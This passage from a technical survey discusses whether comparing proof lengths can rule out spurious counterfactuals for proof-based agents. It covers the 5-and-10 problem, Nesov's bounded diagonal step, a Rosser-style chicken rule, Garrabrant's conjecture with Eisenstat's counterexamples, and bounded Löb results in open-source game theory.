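The remedies described so far depend on which theory an agent searches and in what order, but none of them compares the lengths of proofs. In the 5-and-10 problem, "A()=10 → U()=10" follows from the text of U in a few lines. Proving a spurious "A()=10 → U()=0" requires showing that the agent doesn't take the 10, which may require Löb's theorem and facts about the agent's program. An agent that trusted the shorter proof might therefore pick the genuine statement.

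### A test for silly implications

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested calling an implication P → Q silly if either ¬P or Q has a strictly shorter proof than the implication. Any proof of ¬P becomes a proof of P → Q with an extra line or two. So if the shortest way to prove the implication is to refute P, the refutation is slightly shorter and the implication counts as silly.

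The part about Q is too strict for choosing actions. If U returns 5 whatever the agent does, "U()=5" has a shorter proof than "A()=a → U()=5", but the implication still correctly describes what a leads to. According to another comment in the discussion, unconditional proofs about the world are acceptable, and only proofs that go through "the agent doesn't do this" are a problem. So the useful part of the test is to treat a utility statement as suspect if "A()≠a" has a shorter proof than the statement does.

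Slepnev replied that he could make the test fall into Löbian traps by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any proof that the agent behaves well would then depend on the order in which the system lists its proofs, and "we have no idea how to talk formally about such things".

Such a trap is easy to build. Suppose the agent searches proofs up to a fixed length and trusts the shortest one for each action, and someone adds "A()=10 → U()=0" to PA as an axiom. The statement now has a one-line proof, so the agent values taking the 10 at 0 and takes the 5. That makes the axiom true, and since the agent halts, PA could have proved it anyway by tracing the agent's run. The altered system therefore has exactly the same theorems as PA. The test doesn't catch the axiom, because its proof takes one line, while refuting "A()=10" by combining the axiom with the genuine "A()=10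 → U()=10" takes a few.

### A valid proof from a malicious searcher

An agent can also go wrong with an unaltered formal system if something else chooses which proofs it sees. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent A that receives a proof from a separate program Q and checks it before acting.

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1:  return 5
    otherwise:      return 10

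A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
       A(Q())=a → U()=u  and  A(Q())≠a → U()≤u:
        return a
    otherwise: choose in some other way
```

A requires a proof that action a yields u and that no other action yields more. Q is a separate program because a proof P can't be long enough to contain statements about A(P), which would have to include P itself. Statements about A(Q()) only need to include the text of Q.

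Let X be the sentence "A(Q())=1 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 → U()≤5". Q goes through all proofs until it finds one of X, then returns it. Quining lets X and Q refer to each other. The trap works as follows:

1. Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof of X and passes it to A.
2. A checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1.
3. U returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its premise is false.
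4. So if X is provable, X is true. The formal system can carry out this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

Q therefore finds a proof, and A takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10. Checking the proof more carefully wouldn't help, because every line is valid. The post concludes that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid arguments, since valid arguments can lead it to arbitrary actions.

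Comparing proof lengths gives only a weak defence here. The equivalence of X and "A(Q())=1" follows from the text of U in a few lines, so their shortest proofs have almost the same length. The test would have to reject the second half of X because of a difference of a few lines, and that difference could depend on how the system writes its proofs.

The post also explains how this could happen by accident. Suppose U runs a long computation before it returns 10. The genuine proof that action 2 is better has to follow that computation, so it becomes long. The spurious proof for action 1 can ignore that branch of U, so it stays about as short as before. A proof searcher may then find the spurious proof first if it starts with the actions likely to have short proofs, which looks like a harmless way to save time. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead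 the agent to the right action.

### Nesov's diagonal method without an oracle

An agent without an oracle can't check whether PA ever proves that it avoids an action, but it only needs protection from such proofs until it decides. Nesov therefore proposes a bounded version of the chicken rule, which he calls the finite diagonal step. Before comparing utilities, the agent applies the rule to all proofs up to a certain length.

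The diagonal step must search proofs up to a little over twice the length of the genuine ones. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the proofs of "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000" have length at most L, and the agent compares utilities using proofs no longer than L. A spurious "A()=1 → U()=0" could mislead the agent only if that statement also had a proof no longer than L. Appending that proof to the genuine one and adding a few lines would give a proof of A()≠1 with length at most 2L plus those few lines. The diagonal step would find this proof, which can't happen if the theory is sound, so every utility statement the agent finds is genuine.

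The argument requires protecting the agent beyond length L, because the combined proof could be longer than L. Searching all candidate proofs up to length 2L takes roughly the square of the original time, because there are about as many strings of length 2L as there are pairs of strings of length L.

The agent's designer must also know L. A commenter, endoself, objected that changing the bound changes the agent, and can therefore change the lengths of proofs about it. Nesov agreed that for some agents, no increase in the bound might be enough. In his example, the proofs use only the text of U and treat A as a black box, so L stays the same. In general, L must still be an upper bound after the agent is rewritten to search up to 2L.

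Let b be the length up to which the agent is protected, and let ℓ(b) be the length of the longest genuine proof it then needs. The method requires b to be slightly more than 2ℓ(b). If b appears in those proofs only as a written number, ℓ(b) grows about as fast as the number of digits in b, and a large enough b works. If the proofs have to trace the agent's search step by step, ℓ(b) grows faster than b, and there may be no suitable b. This could happen with a predictor whose code differs from the agent's, because proofs about that universe may need facts about how the agent works.

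Nesov also tries the method on a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is much weaker than the agent. An agent that can simulate the predictor learns what is in the second box and takes both boxes, so a good predictor leaves the second box empty. Nesov proposes that the predictor fill the second box only if it proves that the agent will take only that box. The agent takes both boxes if a short search proves that the predictor fills the second one. If the predictor's proofs are sound, this search can't succeed, because the agent would then take both boxes and make the prediction false. Wei Dai objected that a powerful agent would still discover the prediction by simulation. Nesov answered that the agent decides before it searches that far, using a proof of what the predictor does if the agent takes one box. He left open whether one can prove that this works.

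### A version based on Rosser's trick

In 2023, a LessWrong user rediscovered the chicken rule in a form that doesn't need L in advance. This form is based on a trick of the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who used a sentence stating that for any proof of it, there is a shorter proof of its negation.

The agent considers its actions one at a time. For action a, it goes through PA's proofs in order of length, looking for a proof of either a utility statement about a or A()≠a. If it finds a proof of A()≠a, it takes a at once. If it finds a proof of a utility statement, it finishes checking proofs of the same length, records the utility and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it takes the one with the highest recorded utility. The universe must be transparent, or the search for a utility might never end.

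Suppose the shortest proof of any utility statement about a has length n. Then every proof of A()≠a is longer than n. If one of length n or less existed, the agent would find it and take a. The agent's run would be a finite computation, so PA could also prove A()=a, which would make PA inconsistent. The argument therefore needs only the consistency of PA. The oracle version sometimes needs more, because PA can't prove that an unlimited search has failed.

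So the agent never records a utility that PA derives by first refuting the action. But a wrong value could still have a short proof of some other kind. Suppose this proof has length n and the proof of the correct value has a greater length m. Combined, they give a refutation of the action with length a little over n+m, which is beyond the length the agent checks. The post suggests searching further, for example to n+100, but that covers this case only if m is smaller than the added margin. Nesov's bound covers it because L is at least as large as m, but using this bound requires knowing L.

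### Garrabrant's conjecture

At a workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could pick out genuine counterfactuals in general, and not only those about an agent's actions:

**If the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.**

For example, "the second box is empty" should be a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes" in Newcomb's problem, even for someone who takes only one. Garrabrant left "legitimate", "much shorter" and the proof system undefined because a precise version would have ruled out some counterexamples for technical reasons, and he wanted to know whether the idea was right. The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition for legitimacy. Most people at the workshop expected it to fail, but after trying many times to refute it without success, they named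 it the "Trolljecture".

The conjecture compares φ → ψ with φ → ¬ψ, while the test for silly implications compares φ → ψ with ¬φ. A short proof of ¬φ gives short proofs of both implications, so if φ → ψ has a much shorter proof than φ → ¬ψ, it also has a much shorter proof than ¬φ.

Sam Eisenstat refuted the conjecture in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, with the following universe and agent:

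```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent:  return 10
        otherwise:            return 0
    otherwise:                return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10":  return 1
    otherwise:                      return 2
```

PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would yield 10. The ranks show what PA proves about it.

| Rank | Agent takes | It gets | "A()=1 → U()=0" | "A()=1 → U()=10" | "A()≠1" |
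|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | 0 | true | false | false |
| 1 and above | action 2 | 5 | true | true | true |

At rank 0 every search succeeds, so the agent takes action 1. It gets 0 because PA is inconsistent there. From rank 1 on, the search fails because "A()=1 → U()=10" is false at rank 0, and the agent takes action 2. Of the three statements, only "A()=1 → U()=0" holds at every rank, so it is the only one PA proves.

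Comparing proof lengths doesn't help here, because there is only one proof to measure. PA proves that action 1 yields 0, but doesn't prove that it yields 10 or that the agent avoids action 1. Both the conjecture and the test for silly implications therefore accept the value 0. By the same reasoning, the conjecture implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1. Fallenstein's problem about playing chicken is also a counterexample.

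### Reasoning backwards from the action

Eisenstat also proves "A()=1 → U()=0" without ranks, which helps to show where the value 0 comes from. Suppose that A()=1 and U()≠0.

1. Since U()≠0, PA is consistent.
2. Since A()=1, the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10".
3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so PA also proves A()=1.
4. Since PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove "A()=1 → U()=0". It is therefore consistent to add "A()=1 and U()≠0" to PA.

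So adding "A()=1 and U()≠0" to PA gives a theory that proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this theory is inconsistent, so PA proves that A()=1 and U()≠0 can't both be true.

Eisenstat objects to step 2, which he calls "causally backwards". The search causes the action, but the proof runs from the action to what the search must have found. Someone reasoning about a causal model would instead cut the links between the action and its causes before asking what follows from the action. Eisenstat notes that nobody has a good counterpart of this operation for logical statements.

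*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* also gives a version in which the agent searches only proofs of length up to n, to meet the objection that an infinite search or a missing proof makes the comparison unfair. The proof that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only like log n, because n appears in it as a written number. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent and finding that it takes action 2. But that proof must be longer than n. Otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would prove that the agent gets both 10 and 0. Any proof of A()≠1 must be about as long, since adding a line or two to it proves that action 1 yields 10. The proof of the wrong value, 0, is therefore shorter by a margin that increases as n grows.

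### Assuming the action in a stronger theory

PA+1 excludes rank 0, the only rank where the agent takes action 1. So PA+1 proves A()≠1, and therefore proves every statement of the form "if the agent takes action 1, it gets value v", including the one for 10. This means there are again proofs whose lengths can be compared, which *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* uses to revive the conjecture.

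Let S be a set of axioms, possibly inconsistent, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S. The post assigns φ the value

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

If a proof of φ takes 50 symbols and a proof of ¬φ takes 4,950, then φ gets a score of 0.99 and ¬φ gets about 0.01. To evaluate an action, one adds the assumption that the agent takes it to the axioms of PA+N, for some large N.

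In Eisenstat's example, the axioms of PA+1 together with "A()=1" prove U()=10 almost immediately, from the text of U. Proving U()=0 from them takes longer, because the proof has to derive a contradiction using the second incompleteness theorem. The statement U()=10 therefore correctly gets a value close to 1. The revived conjecture was that high values pick out the right counterfactuals whenever N is large enough and both the agent and the universe can be written in modal logic. The post proposed this for judging an agent from outside and made no claim about an agent that chooses by these values.

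The values are confined closer to 1/2 when the axioms lead quickly to a contradiction. If the shortest contradiction has length c, every value lies between 1/(c+2) and (c+1)/(c+2). The post suggests this might be an advantage, since mathematicians can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but hardly anything if 1+1 were 3.

Eisenstat then found another counterexample. A comment on the post states it for theories that assume PA is sound, not merely consistent. Let X be an arithmetical sentence that is unrelated to the agent and has no short proof or disproof. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action b yields 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof that a yields 10. It finds none, so it takes b.

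Assume that the agent takes a. Its program then implies that PA has a short proof that a yields 10. PA is sound, so a yields 10. This argument is very short and works whether X is true or false, while a proof that a yields 0 would have to settle X. So the method gives 10 even when X is false and a would yield 0. According to an update to the post, the revived conjecture fails too.

The error again comes from reasoning backwards from the action to what the agent must have proved. A commenter who at first defended the result later saw this as a possible failure, but doubted that one could simply forbid such reasoning. An agent also has to reason from its action to the mathematical facts that produced it when it infers what a related program does. Cooperation between programs with different code may depend on such reasoning.

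### Values and probabilities for impossible actions

*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction, the market-based method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. Given a set of assumptions, a statement gets a low value if it is much easier to refute the statement from those assumptions than to refute the assumptions themselves. Under the simplest version of this definition, a statement and its negation can both get high values, so the post adds further conditions, including that the two values sum to 1.

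The resulting values still aren't probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and a market trades four shares, one for each group of three events. Each share pays 1 if an event in its group happens. Proof lengths may make each share worth about 1/2, or about 2 in total. But each event belongs to three groups, so the probabilities of the four statements must add up to 3, and a trader who buys all four shares always gains about 1. The post therefore allows the value of "one of these events happens" to be less than the sum of the events' values. Its author could not show that all the conditions are compatible.

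The method also gives the wrong answer in Eisenstat's original example. PA together with "A()=1" is consistent and refutes U()=10. The method assigns the value 0 to any statement that consistent assumptions refute, so it gives the same result as PA, that action 1 would yield 0.

*Logical Induction* (2016), which introduced the original method, expressed the hope that a good reasoner under logical uncertainty would also answer counterpossible questions sensibly. But Garrabrant showed that bets about an action the agent never takes can keep it from taking that action. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Eisenstat says that a market can solve the 5-and-10 problem if it respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. Once "A()=10 → U()=10" has been proved, no trader can push the market's expected utility for taking the 10 below 10.

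*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) replaces proofs about actions with hypotheses that promise rewards. The agent faces decision problems repeatedly, tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follows those whose promised rewards it receives. A false hypothesis that the 10 is worthless can't avoid refutation forever by stopping the agent from taking the 10, because the agent keeps testing hypotheses that promise more. But this standard of rationality applies to a long series of decisions, so it doesn't determine what a proof-based agent should conclude about an action in a single decision.

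### What bounded proof search adds

Most results about proof-based agents assume unlimited searches, which leaves open whether a realistic limit would remove the spurious proofs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that search for proofs of up to k symbols. They check their results in the proof assistant Lean and use a bounded form of Löb's theorem due to Andrew Critch. Let φ[k] be a sentence about a program with search limit k. If the system proves, for all large k, that φ[k] is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ[k] has such a proof for all large k.

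The theorem applies to the agent from *Embedded Agency* that takes the 5 if it proves the 5 is better. If the agent's search is limited by proof length instead of time, it can find the spurious proof when k is large enough. Critch had assumed that the system can verify a proof with a proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker polynomial bound for their system and show that this bound is enough, so the theorem no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

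They also found a spurious implication in an example from the earlier literature. A program called DIMCID defects if it finds a proof, of length at most k, that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* said that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but for large enough k it defects against every program. If DIMCID could prove that it defects, it could also prove the implication, because the premise that it cooperates would be false, and it would then defect. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, it does find such a proof, so it defects.

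The proof system in Duclaux and colleagues' work treats the two actions symmetrically, so exchanging their names throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. This prevents the crudest rigging that Slepnev described, in which the system itself favours proofs about one action. But a universe can still make one action harder to analyse, as the long computation did in the 2012 example.

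A proof that a bounded search failed can be longer than any proof the search covered. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the program finds none and defects, so the statement that it defects is true but has no proof that short. This argument applies Nesov's diagonal step to a single action.

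With unlimited searches, an agent can move from PA to PA+1 to prove that a search in PA failed. With bounded searches, Duclaux and colleagues point out, it can only move to a larger limit, and how much larger depends on an open question about consistency. For every n, the system can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Proving this takes at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. Of the 78 pairings of programs they examined, 9 depend on questions of this kind. Ranking statements by proof length has the same difficulty when one of the statements is true only because a search failed.

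A related open problem in Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) is how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants in some standard system. He suggests starting with a weak system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest limit at which they cooperate. In the 5-and-10 problem, such a bound would give a length by which the spurious proof must appear. Determining how far an agent can safely search would also require a lower bound on the length of that proof, which the diagonal methods provide only for agents that use them.
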